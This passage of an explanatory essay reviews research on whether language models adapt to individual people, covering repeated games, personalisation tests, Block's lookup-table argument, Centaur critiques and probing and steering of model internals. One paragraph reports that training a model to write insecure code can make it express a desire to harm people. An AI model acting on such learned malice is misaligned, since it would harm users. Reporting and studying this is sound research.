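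People can nevertheless beat a bot like this. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) reports human win rates of 58% to 67% against the four simplest bots, two of which based each move on their own previous one. The program for people can account for these wins because it also learns which move has worked after each pair of previous moves. It can learn to play scissors after the bot plays rock without predicting that the bot will play paper next. A player can therefore adapt to an opponent by learning what works, without accurately predicting the opponent's moves.

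Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as proven accounts of how people or models decide. The program for people describes average play, so it can't show how one person differs from another.

All the opponents were bots, which is a more serious limit for the question of imitation. The study shows that language models can learn an opponent's pattern during a game, but not that they can learn an individual person's habits. The bots' patterns were much stronger than most human habits. If a bot follows its rule 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly between the other two moves, about five rounds are enough for 20-to-1 evidence for the rule over random play. Reaching the same level of evidence for the average preference for rock that Dyson and colleagues found would take about 2,600 rounds. Many of the rules were also simple enough for a model to recognise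 from its training, which is why the earlier test used an invented habit.

An agent built by Cross and colleagues shows how a system can misidentify an opponent's strategy. It asks a language model to suggest descriptions of the strategy, then checks how well each one predicts the opponent's next moves. With GPT-4o, the agent did worse than chance against a bot that copied the player's previous move. The agent often decided that the bot was playing whatever would beat that move. After playing rock, it would expect paper, choose scissors, and lose to the bot's rock. When given correct descriptions of the strategies, the agent won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots in the study.

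### Evidence of rigid play

Other experiments have found models that hardly adjust to their opponents. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, against two bots. One repeated its move after a win and moved up to the beating move after a loss. The other followed a less natural rule, changing its move after a win and repeating it after a loss. People beat the first bot by an average of 2.0 rounds and the second by 6.4. The models beat the first by 4.5 rounds but lost to the second by 6.4. These results would make sense if the models predicted that opponents would repeat winning moves, and kept predicting this when the record contradicted it. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and the models are now old.

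Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, claims more broadly that LLM agents play rigidly. In level-k theory, a level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players favour rock, the program that always plays paper is a level-1 player. A static player stays at one level whatever the opponent does.

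Teo's main evidence comes from a game in which four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains from contributions but each contributor loses. People start by giving about half their tokens, then give about 0.9 fewer each round. Qwen 2.5 models of every size kept their contributions steady or raised them slightly. When Teo told the 32-billion-weight model how much the others were giving, it gave more when they gave more, about as strongly as people do. But its contributions didn't decline over the rounds as people's do, and it didn't give less in the last round even when the prompt said which round was last.

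This is limited evidence about adapting to people. Each model played in a group with copies of itself that had the same settings, so it may have had little reason to change. Teo also notes that larger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round.

A model may also predict a partner correctly and fail to act on the prediction. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues) paired GPT-4 with a partner in a game where both players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. The partner alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, so the two coordinated only half the time. Separate checks showed that GPT-4 could predict the partner's choices, and it coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's choice before making its own.

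Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found that some models played rigidly and others flexibly. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. People playing the employee changed their choice in 46% of rounds, compared with 0.4% for DeepSeek and 4% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers prompted these two models to predict the employer's choice first, the rate rose to 39% for DeepSeek and 70% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 changed its choice in 53% of rounds without being prompted for predictions.

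Asking for predictions raised the scores of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, and Gemini's were worse than chance. A model can evidently score higher against an opponent without predicting that opponent any better, perhaps because the model itself has become less predictable.

Sohail and colleagues also had people, DeepSeek and GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against algorithms at levels 0, 1 and 2, with letters instead of move names. GPT-5 outscored people against all three, with the largest lead against the most sophisticated one, so language models are not all rigid. However, telling three levels apart is a form of type recognition, and the opponents were again algorithms. Each model played only one opponent per game and saw only the last ten rounds, so the experiment couldn't show how a model would react if its opponent changed.

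### Why tit-for-tat looks like imitation

The simplest way to respond to a partner is to copy what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the game is repeated, a player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous choice. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), learning agents rediscovered this strategy when researchers trained them to take account of how their actions affected the other player's learning.

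Tit-for-tat repeats its partner's previous choice, so it cooperates with a generous partner and defects against a selfish one about as often as they do. But this is local copying, because it uses only the last choice and estimates nothing about either partner.

The table shows its choices against a partner who defects in every third round (C means cooperate and D means defect).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
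|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |

Over a long game, tit-for-tat and its partner each cooperate two-thirds of the time, but they make the same choice in only a third of rounds. A program that cooperated at random two-thirds of the time would match the partner more often, in five rounds out of nine on average. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move, so it doesn't react to the defection in round nine until round ten. A system that had learned the partner's cycle could forecast that defection.

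Current models can play much like this. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied 180 people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 and 54 who played each other. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. When the players couldn't chat, tit-for-tat accounted for an estimated 90% of GPT-5.2's play. The model also cooperated at the start of at least 90% of games, and people were almost always the first to defect.

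These estimates need careful interpretation because different strategies often produce the same choices. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Until someone defects, it makes the same choices as tit-for-tat or a strategy that always cooperates. People cooperated much more with chat, and the share of rounds that came after a defection was about 16%, compared with 46.5% without chat. When people could chat before each game but not during it, the estimates for GPT-5.2 changed to 47% tit-for-tat and 43% grim trigger. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the different choices the model faced, not to a change in the model. A system may therefore seem to have changed its strategy only because its partners behaved differently.

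The experiment couldn't show whether GPT-5.2 learns about individuals over time. Each person played seven games, but the researchers reset the model before each one, and games lasted only about five rounds on average. A direct test would give a model long records from two partners who behaved very differently but made the same final choice. Tit-for-tat would respond identically to both because it copies the partner's last move, while a system that has estimated how often each partner defects should give different forecasts.

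### Adapting to a user in conversation

In conversation, the evidence about a person comes from what she writes. It may conflict with what the chatbot already has on record, including its system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation). Some small exploratory tests in 2026 used system prompts that misdescribed the user. In one scenario, the prompt described a young child, but the messages discussed pensions and investments. DeepSeek V4 Pro acknowledged in its written reasoning that these were adult concerns, but kept explaining them with analogies for children. It more readily dropped a false description of the user's expertise, although in those cases the user had often asked outright for more advanced material. Llama 3.3 70B tended to follow the system prompt's description throughout.

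These tests are suggestive at best, because another language model played the user, DeepSeek completed only seven scenarios, and the models that judged the conversations sometimes counted a response to a direct request as adaptation. The tests also can't show that the models failed to learn about the user, because a system prompt both describes the user and gives instructions. DeepSeek may have inferred that the user was an adult but kept using simple language because that was its assigned task.

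Researchers could separate these possibilities by presenting the same description as a possibly outdated note from the user's account, with no instruction to follow it. They could also ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, how old the user probably is. If its estimate changes but its answers don't, the model has learned something about the user that it isn't using.

A model can also fail by adapting too readily. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) presents PERSIST, a benchmark for how models handle weak or misleading evidence about a user. Each conversation first establishes some stable facts about the person, then introduces passing moods or ambiguous remarks, and finally puts pressure on the model to abandon what it has learned. Depending on the evidence, the model should keep its earlier picture of the user, resist the pressure, ask a question, answer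 cautiously or adapt. For example, a vegetarian who says a friend's steak smelled good hasn't changed her diet. If she later asks for several recipes with meat and says she has started eating it again, the model should update its picture of her.

A model given a description of a user has the same problem as any predictor with a strong prior. It may be sensible to keep to the description after one odd remark, but not after 30 messages that contradict it. A useful test therefore varies the amount of contrary evidence and records when the model's estimate changes. It should also include users whose description is accurate, because a model that dropped every description after ten messages would otherwise seem very responsive.

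### Changing the opponent during a game

In games, researchers can test for adaptation by changing the opponent's habit partway through. Suppose a scripted rock-paper-scissors player repeats 80% of its winning moves and then, without warning, starts repeating only 20%. The researchers should vary when this happens and include games in which it never does, so that a system can't succeed by changing its forecasts at a set time.

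Testers should record the system's predictions of the opponent's actions as well as its own moves, since Akata and colleagues found that a model may not act on what it predicts. Asking for a prediction can change how a model plays, so testers should ask a separate copy that doesn't continue the game. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* uses a suitable question, asking the model for the probability of each of the opponent's actions given the history so far.

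The lag is how much play it takes after the change for the system to adjust. The table gives the number of wins it takes for the forecast of a repeat to fall to 0.5, assuming the player repeats at exactly the stated rates. Most of the predictors are from the earlier examples. The last one discounts old observations using the discount factor γ introduced earlier, here set to 0.9.

| Predictor | Lag if she changes after 20 wins | Lag if she changes after 60 wins | Final forecast |
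|---|---|---|---|
| Population rule | Never adjusts | Never adjusts | 0.60 |
| Local copying | Usually 1 | Usually 1 | Jumps between 0.20 and 0.80 |
| Memorising predictor (two types) | 22 | 62 | 0.30 |
| Generalising predictor | 23 | 63 | Approaches 0.20 |
| Generalising predictor with discounting | 7 | 7 | About 0.20 |

A short lag doesn't necessarily mean better adaptation, since local copying produces the shortest lag. The lag mainly shows how much weight a system gives to old evidence. If the lag grows with the length of the first phase, the system is probably counting all rounds equally. The lag barely distinguishes the memorising predictor from the generalising one, so the game has to continue long enough to show where the forecast settles. If the player wins a third of her rounds, even a lag of 23 wins takes about 70 rounds.

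An agent that adjusts quickly can also overreact to an opponent's occasional lapses. Cross and colleagues' agent scores each description of its opponent between −1 and 1. After each prediction, it moves the score 30% of the way towards 1 if the prediction was right, or towards −1 if it was wrong. It fully relies on a description only while the score is above 0.7. One wrong prediction lowers a perfect score to 0.4, so the agent immediately starts searching for alternatives. A correct alternative needs about three right predictions in a row to pass 0.7, so the agent could adjust within about five rounds if it generated the right description at once. But a bot that breaks its own rule in one round out of ten will repeatedly trigger the same search, although two right predictions are enough to restore the old description.

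A change after the switch could still have some other cause, such as the growing length of the prompt. A yoked control tests for this by giving one copy of the system the record of another person's game. Suppose two copies play Ana. The first is shown her own rounds. The second is shown Ben's rounds as they happened, except that the result of the latest round comes from Ana's game, because the copy needs it to forecast her next move. Ana changes her habit in round 100, and Ben changes his in round 140. If the system is adapting, the first copy's forecasts should shift soon after round 100 and the second's soon after round 140. If both shift at the same time, the system isn't responding to the record. Before the changes, the comparison also works as a history swap, so the first copy should predict Ana better than the second.

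The replay has to include both players' moves from Ben's game, because his habit depends on who won each round.

Because real people won't change a habit on command, researchers can instead replace one player, Ana, with another, Ben, in the middle of a session without telling the system. If the two are of the same type but have different habits, a forecast based on that type should stay the same, while one fitted to Ana should gradually shift towards Ben's habits. Researchers should estimate both players' habits from separate games against the same system, because people may play differently once it starts to exploit them.

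## What matching behaviour can show about the process behind it

Nearly all the tests so far have changed a system's input and compared the outputs. But two systems could give the same forecast for every possible record and arrive at it in different ways, so a system that passes all these tests may work quite differently from a person.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers list every conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It repeats the search after each new sentence. Block suggests that the programmers might choose the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine would then imitate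 one person very well, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

In another of his examples, a man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. A program that identifies players by their style would attribute his moves on the first board to the second grandmaster, although Jones has no idea how she plays.

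Block discusses a rough estimate that his machine would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against defining intelligence as a capacity to give sensible replies. Someone could amend that definition to exclude systems whose storage needs grow so explosively. Block thinks this would concede his point, because the amended definition refers to the internal process.

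*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) questions whether Block's machine is unintelligent. It argues that a program could build the machine's table automatically by working out how a computer model of a mind would respond to every possible input. The table would then be an optimised version of that model, and anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

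Whether a system has adapted to a person doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose someone runs the generalising predictor from the earlier examples on every possible record of 20 rounds and stores the forecasts in a table. The table's forecasts would change with a player's record and come to fit her better than a forecast for her type. The table would also pass a history swap, as the original predictor does. It would therefore meet the definition of person-specific adaptation, which doesn't specify a process. But the table has no entry for round 21. McDermott points out that Block's machine also needs a fixed time limit.

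### How large the table would have to be

A round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible combinations of moves, so 20 rounds have 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible histories. A table with a one-byte forecast for each history would fill about 12 million one-terabyte drives. For 30 rounds, it would need about 3.5 billion times as many. Centaur has 70 billion weights. If each weight held one forecast, the model could store forecasts for every history of up to 11 rounds, but not for every history of 12.

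Filling the table from real games would be even harder. A million recorded games would cover at most one in every 12 trillion possible 20-round histories. A model of limited size that forecasts well from new records therefore can't be looking up whole histories. It must be using something the new records share with the records in its training data.

This still leaves many possible processes. After *k* repeats in *n* wins, the generalising predictor's forecast is (6 + *k*)/(10 + *n*), which depends on only two numbers. There are 231 combinations of these numbers for up to 20 wins, so a table with 231 entries can reproduce all the forecasts. Several other programs would give exactly the same ones:

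- One keeps a count of wins and repeats and calculates the fraction.
- One keeps a running estimate, as many psychological models of learning do. After each win, it changes its forecast from *p* to *p* + (*x* − *p*)/(11 + *n*), where *x* is 1 if she repeated her move and 0 if she switched, and *n* is the number of earlier wins.
- One stores nothing between forecasts and rereads the whole record each time, much as a language model receives the record in its prompt.

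The program that rereads the record and the one that keeps a running estimate make identical forecasts for every record, so researchers can't tell them apart by comparing forecasts. Other interventions might distinguish them. For example, if researchers deleted the early rounds from the record halfway through a game, the program that rereads it would change its forecast, but the one with a running estimate would not.

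When two programs would behave differently in some situation, an experiment that creates that situation can help rule one out. For example, after a person changes their habits, a predictor that gives less weight to older rounds of a game will usually adjust faster than one that counts all rounds equally. Behavioural tests can therefore rule out many possible processes, but they can't distinguish between those that behave the same way in every situation tested.

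### Predicting people without explaining them

Centaur's critics raise a broader version of this problem. Even if Centaur uses the content of its prompts, as the ablations indicate, its success may reveal little about how people think. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a theory of cognition has to rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows memories to become more available as time passes, or people to remember longer lists of words better than shorter ones. They expect that Centaur could reproduce such patterns if its training data contained them.

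They also argue that if Centaur had predicted badly, finding the fault would not have corrected any theory of the mind. The fault might have been in the training data, the fine-tuning method or any of the 70 billion weights. Their title borrows the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase "not even wrong" to make this point.

This is a serious objection to Centaur as an explanation of human thought, but it is much weaker against the claim that a model adapts to individuals. A system that adapts to people must be flexible because some people have unusual habits. The claim can also turn out to be false. When the Cross-Centaur model predicted choices in a different category of task, a stranger's record was almost as useful as the participant's own. Orr and colleagues themselves suggest using Centaur for personalised prediction in areas such as medicine and disaster response.

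Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for the inference from human-level performance to a human-like process. They propose scoring models on their structure as well as their performance. For the two-step spaceship task, they took four requirements from theories of human learning:

- The system updates its estimates after each reward.
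- It plans using the probability that each first choice leads to each second stage.
- It remembers the first choice until the outcome arrives.
- Its memory has a limited capacity, like a person's.

Centaur met only the requirement to remember the first choice, which counted for a sixth of the total.

Some of these scores are questionable. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur zero for learning from rewards because its weights don't change during the task. But material in a prompt can have the same effect on a transformer's calculations as a small change in its weights, as described in an earlier section, so fixed weights don't show that the model never updates an estimate. Researchers would have to look for such estimates in its internal states.

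Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five other language models information about the task's rewards, without fine-tuning them on human choices. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. If models can do this without such fine-tuning, Centaur's score is weak evidence that its fine-tuning produced a human-like process. However, the researchers had to estimate the other models' probabilities by sampling 150 responses for each choice, and they call the comparison with Centaur only descriptive. The other models are also large language models, so they may have made their predictions in much the same way as Centaur.

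### Does predicting people require a model of them?

Other researchers think that learning to predict text can lead a system to represent the people who wrote it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models sometimes infer the beliefs and goals of a text's probable author, and that these inferences affect the text the models produce. Documents in a large collection often contradict one another, but most were written by someone with fairly consistent views. If an essay begins by claiming that rutabagas are sentient, a model can predict the rest better by estimating what else the writer believes.

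Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of an artificial encyclopedia with 10,000 articles. Each article had an author of one of three types. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets. The articles had no author labels, but halfway through a new article, a probe could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it wrote text of that type 89% of the time.

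This is a clear example of type recognition, because writers of the same type were interchangeable. There was nothing individual to learn, and a predictor that had memorised three entries could have done the task. Andreas also cautions that evidence from real language models covers only narrow parts of people's beliefs and goals.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the stronger claim that accurate prediction requires a model of the people in a text. In one of its examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. Continuing the story involves keeping track of what each wants and what Linda doesn't know. According to the paper, language models learn to simulate many such characters, and later training selects and refines one of them as the AI assistant.

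Marks and colleagues support this theory with the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it express a desire to harm people. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. In their view, writing insecure code unasked suggests a malicious character, while writing it on request suggests a helpful one. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

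Most of this evidence doesn't concern adaptation to a new person. Marks and colleagues also mention continuing a speech by Barack Obama, but a model can do that if it saw his speeches in training. David and Linda appear in only a few sentences, so the model presumably relies on how ambitious colleagues tend to behave in stories. The insecure-code experiments concern the character the model plays, not its picture of the user. The web forum example from Marks and colleagues is closer to adaptation, because a model may have to predict an unfamiliar writer's next post from her earlier ones.

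Block's machine shows that prediction doesn't logically require a model of anyone. A system with limited capacity can save much space by summarising what an author is like, but training favours a more detailed summary only if it improves the predictions. For the player who repeats 80% of her winning moves, recognising her type lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL) by about 0.066 nats per win compared with the population rule. Learning her own rate lowers it by at most another 0.026. Most of the benefit therefore comes from recognising her type, which takes only a few wins. Learning about individuals helps even less when documents are short, so the argument from prediction supports type recognition more strongly than person-specific adaptation.

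### "Just predicting the next token"

People often reply to all such claims that a language model is just predicting the next token. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that this explanation can replace a richer one only if the two are incompatible and the simpler one is better.

Explaining an AI system's response as text prediction probably doesn't usually rule out that the system has adapted to a particular person. We can explain a person's choice by the activity of her nerve cells without denying that she had a reason for it. Learning to predict can also be a way to learn something else. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of a child who learns addition partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

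The simpler explanation, that a model is predicting the next token, isn't necessarily better either. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is compatible with both superficial pattern-matching and a general ability, so we can't use it to predict how a model will do on an unfamiliar version of a task. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* adds that the same description fits both GPT-2 and GPT-5, so it can't explain why GPT-2 wrote fluent but chaotic English while GPT-5 is a competent coding assistant.

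Saying that a model is "just predicting the next token" doesn't help us tell whether it has adapted to a particular person. The description applies equally to a model that relies on a population pattern, recognises types of people, recalls a person from its training data, copies their recent moves or adapts to them individually. We therefore can't use it to predict which of these models would do worse if the person's history were swapped for someone else's. For the same reason, rejecting the "just" argument doesn't show that a model has adapted to anyone.

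More specific explanations of this kind can succeed. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's training on people's descriptions of their experiences could fully explain why it describes experiences of its own. Similarly, if a chess champion's games were in a model's training data, recall could fully explain why it predicts her moves well. Unlike the general remark about tokens, this explanation can be tested, because the model's advantage should disappear for players whose games were not in its training data.

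### Tracking a person and thinking like her

A system tracks an individual if evidence about her causes its forecasts to change in ways that fit her. Researchers can test this by changing the evidence and keeping everything else the same, much as a drug trial can show that a drug works before anyone understands how. With suitable controls for type of person, prior exposure and local copying, behavioural experiments can provide strong evidence of adaptation, at least for the kinds of people and habits they include.

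A system may match a person's answers without producing them as a person would. Block imagines a robot controlled by a computer that contains a complete description of your psychology. When someone asks the robot for its favourite philosopher, the computer predicts that you would answer "Heraclitus" and makes the robot say so. The robot would match you perfectly, but Block doubts that it would be thinking your thoughts. He admits that he only sketches the argument for this.

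Behaviour can still provide some evidence about the process. By Bayes' rule, a match between a system and people multiplies the odds of a human-like process, relative to some alternative, by

P(match | human-like process) / P(match | alternative process)

Centaur's developers trained it to match people's choices, so many different processes could have produced a good match. If the probability of a match were 0.95 with a humanlike process and 0.90 without one, a match would multiply the odds of a humanlike process by only 1.06. A strange error that people make, but that training didn't encourage, could be much more informative. If the corresponding probabilities were 0.50 and 0.05, seeing the error would multiply the odds by ten. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* likewise recommends studying which errors models make and in what patterns, because everyone makes errors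 of some kind.

Even a striking error can be hard to interpret. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even to a version in which the mother had died. But people make similar mistakes. They readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer, but that doesn't establish that the underlying processes are the same.

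A model can also closely match another process under normal conditions but respond very differently when the inputs change. In Xie's simulations, swapping in another player's payoffs harmed the fine-tuned model's predictions far less than it harmed the predictions of the rule the model had closely matched. To find out whether a model depends on the same information as people, researchers need to make the same changes for both and compare the effects on their choices.

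Orr and colleagues point out that people and Centaur did different versions of the tasks. The original participants often saw images and had to respond quickly, while Centaur read transcripts. Orr and colleagues suggest giving people the transcripts and asking them to fill in the missing responses. If their answers differed from those of the original participants, Centaur's match with the original data would be poor evidence that it does the written task as a person would.

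## Looking for a representation of the person inside the model

Forecasts alone can't show how a model represents a person, so researchers also look inside the model. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. If the model has learned that a rock-paper-scissors player repeats 80% of her winning moves, these numbers should contain some trace of that when it forecasts her next move.

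To look for it, researchers give the model the records of many players whose repeat rates they know. For each player, they save the list of numbers, h, from one layer just before the forecast. They then choose weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

is high for players who often repeat and low for players who rarely do. This is how a probe works. Fitting it doesn't change the model, and researchers test it on players they left out of the fitting.

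A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the numbers while the model is making a forecast. The simplest way is to add a multiple of the probe's weights:

new h = h + αw

Here α sets the size and sign of the change. This intervention is called steering. If the forecast of a repeat goes up when α is positive and down when it is negative, the forecast depends on something that lies in the steering direction. An intervention without a probe is hard to interpret, because a large enough change to any of the numbers will disturb the output. The probe predicts which way the behaviour should move.

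### Player skill in a model that never saw a rating

An early example comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models' only training task was to predict the next character. They received no rules, pictures of the board or player ratings.

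Probes of the larger model still identified the contents of 99.6% of squares correctly in new games. Karvonen then looked for a representation of the skill of the player with the white pieces, using games by players rated either below 1550 or above 2050. A probe distinguished the two groups with 90.5% accuracy. The best probe of an untrained network with random weights reached 69.3%. That network has learned nothing about chess, but its internal states still reflect the moves it receives, which contain clues to skill. The fair baseline for the 90.5% is therefore 69.3% rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

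For the intervention, Karvonen averaged the model's internal states separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. The model then played 5,000 games against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish with this difference added to its states, and 5,000 with it subtracted. The table shows its win rate, counting a draw as half a win.

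| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Almost any damage to a model makes it play worse, so the falls in win rate are limited evidence, although the model still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is more convincing, because random damage is unlikely to improve a model's chess. Karvonen suggests that the model took the random opening moves as a sign of weak players and continued the game at that level. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. Steering with the probe's weights raised the win rate to 42.2%, almost as much as steering with the difference between averages did.

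The model had evidently learned to estimate skill because this helped it predict moves. This is type recognition, as the term is used here, and the probe might not distinguish two players with the same rating.

### Weak moves without a weak player's knowledge

Karvonen's models had to infer skill from the moves. Maia-2 predicts what people at a given rating would play and receives that rating as an input, so researchers can change the rating while keeping the board and the model's weights the same. *Playing Dumb* used this to examine whether the model, when imitating a weaker player, stops representing important facts about the position or represents them but outputs a bad move anyway.

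The researchers selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders, or whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate on the model's states at the lowest.

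Even a network that merely passed the board along could show this stability, because all 172 concepts follow from the board by fixed rules and the model receives the same board at every rating. The interventions are therefore more important to the argument.

In the main experiment, the researchers retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which turns its final internal state into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of its weights. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using the best moves as the correct answers. In the lowest rating band, the model then chose the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. The states at low ratings must therefore have contained most of what the new layers needed. Output layers trained only on states from the highest rating did almost as well, at 80.0%.

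The researchers also tried steering the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal states into many separate features. Amplifying the features most closely associated with each concept raised best-move accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. The concept probes' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

Maia-2 therefore appears to imitate a weak player's moves without reproducing a weak player's knowledge. A beginner might miss a threat because she doesn't understand it, while the model makes the same move even though its internal states represent the threat. This shows why matching behaviour isn't enough to infer a matching process. The study didn't measure what human players know, though, and some beginners may also notice a threat and fail to act on it.

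The figure of 82.8% also needs care, because it comes only from positions where the rating setting made the difference between a blunder and the best move, not from ordinary games. The best move in these positions always dealt with the concept in question, for example by saving a threatened piece, so a new output layer could learn to save the piece every time without learning when another move matters more. On positions that involved other concepts, the new layers did lose most of their advantage, and from the second-lowest rating band upwards they did worse than the original layer.

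The researchers also caution that their success in the output layer doesn't show that Maia-2 normally adjusts to skill there. The rating enters earlier, in the transformer blocks, and all ratings share one output layer. Retraining shows what someone can recover from the internal states, but it doesn't show how the original model turns a rating into a worse move.

### When a probe only restates the record

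For an individual, the equivalent of the chessboard is the record of her moves. If a model has 200 of her moves in its prompt, its internal states will contain information about her even if the model doesn't use it. A probe that detects only this record can therefore appear to have found a representation of the person.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that a predictor could get from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score it could get from all of it. The useful figure is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

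share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies and have to infer how much the true effects differ between those studies. On a new kind of data, the probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information, not because the model's representation got worse. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. Similarly, a low probe score for a player's habit after ties might only mean that she has tied very few rounds.

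These reference points help interpret the probe results from *Cross-Centaur*, a model that predicts a person's choices in one psychology task from her choices in another. For most of the tasks, the researchers calculated a score for each participant, such as how often she chose the riskier of two lotteries. They then trained probes to predict from the model's internal states whether her score was above or below the median, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table compares Cross-Centaur with Qwen3-8B, the original language model before it was trained on human choices.

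| Tasks | Same task: Qwen3-8B | Same task: Cross-Centaur | Same category: Qwen3-8B | Same category: Cross-Centaur | Other category: Qwen3-8B | Other category: Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.724 | 0.734 | 0.583 | 0.634 | 0.567 | 0.609 |
| Tradeoff | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.438 | 0.477 |
| Structure | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.533 | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.632 |
| Social | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.574 | 0.553 |

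When the record came from the same task, the two models scored nearly the same in three of the four categories. Training on thousands of human decisions raised the bandit score only from 0.724 to 0.734. The record in the prompt already shows how often the participant took risks or how well she did, so a program that counted choices could classify most participants correctly. A score of 0.73 therefore can't show that a model represents anything about the person beyond what is in the record.

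The results across tasks are more informative, because the prompt doesn't contain the choices that determine the score. Cross-Centaur beat the untrained model in seven of these eight comparisons, although one of those seven scores, 0.477, is worse than guessing. The largest gain by far, from 0.531 to 0.749, was in tradeoff tasks when the prompt contained a record from another tradeoff task. This fits the history swap, where using a stranger's record from another task in the same category hurt performance most in tradeoff tasks.

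The two tests give different results on structure tasks. With a record from another category, the probe score rose from 0.533 to 0.632, yet swapping in a stranger's record made no difference to the predictions. Cross-Centaur's states may contain information about the person that the model doesn't use in its predictions. The gain could also be due to chance, since an accuracy measured on about 60 people has a standard error of about 0.06. An intervention could help settle this, but the study didn't include one.

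*Cross-Centaur* also gives a visual example. The researchers gave the model people's records from a gambling task and looked in its internal states for their willingness to take risks in a card game. Adding a description of the card game to the prompt made the states order people more clearly by how much risk they took in that game, although the model had seen none of their card-game choices. The model may therefore work out what a record implies about someone only once it knows which task comes next. But the states contain thousands of numbers and only about 100 people did both tasks, so a direction fitted to them can separate them by luck. The pattern needs to be checked on people left out of the fitting.

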